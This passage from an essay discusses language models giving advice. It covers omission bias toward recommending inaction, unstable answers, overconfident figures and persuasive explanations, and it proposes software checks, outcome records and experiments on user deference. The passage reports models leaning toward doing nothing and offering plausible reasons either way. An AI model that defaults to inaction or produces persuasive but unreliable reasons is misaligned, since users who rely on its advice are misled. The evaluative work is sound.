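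The last sentence of the answer gives the facts that would change the advice. Judges who improved on a risk score used information that the software lacked, and users can do the same only if they know which information matters. Models seem able to supply such conditions. When Jensen and colleagues allowed answers outside the fixed menu, models that gave them tended to combine options or attach conditions to them.

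The software could check the model's answer for the faults that the tests revealed before showing it to the user. It could ask the model whether to call the plumber, and separately whether to cancel a plumber already booked for tonight at the same extra cost. If the model recommends doing nothing both times, its answer depends on the default, and the software should tell the user that it has no reliable advice. Running each question several times would catch the instability that Jensen and colleagues found. Asking for free text and having a second model record the recommendation, as Huang did, would avoid the bias toward the word "no". These checks take more computing time, but they don't require agreement about the right answer.

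The 3% figure may still be wrong. A language model can produce a number as fluently as a reason, and only a record of outcomes can show whether the number is accurate. The record has to include people who called a plumber as well as those who waited, or it will miss the needless visits, as court records miss needless detentions. It is easy to find out whether a visit was needed, because a plumber who comes at night can usually tell whether the pipe was about to fail. No such inspection exists for advice on whether to report a colleague, so designers should be more hesitant to show a percentage there.

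### The risk of undue deference

A message that gives numbers, costs and conditions may also persuade people who ought to doubt it. Maier mentions research in which people rated language models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's. The film studies showed that even a wrong answer can raise confidence, and in an experiment described earlier, an AI's explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. A model that leans towards inaction can produce plausible reasons for not making a payment and equally plausible reasons for letting it go through, but each user sees only one set of reasons.

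Some deference is desirable. Judges who detain low-risk defendants and doctors who prescribe needless antibiotics would often do better to follow advice to hold back. Deference becomes a problem when people follow bad advice of this kind as readily as good advice. The film studies can't show whether people do this, because almost all of the AI's answers were wrong, leaving no good advice for comparison. The AI also gave its answers without a probability or a condition, so the studies don't show whether a message like the plumbing example would make people check more or less.

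If a model is asked to present the case for acting as a safeguard, the order matters. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models that first gave an answer and then argued against it ended up with more omission bias than before. A safer design would request the strongest case for acting separately, before the model has recommended anything, and show it next to the advice to wait. An experiment could give users both good and bad advice and compare override rates to measure whether this design leads them to reject the bad advice more often.
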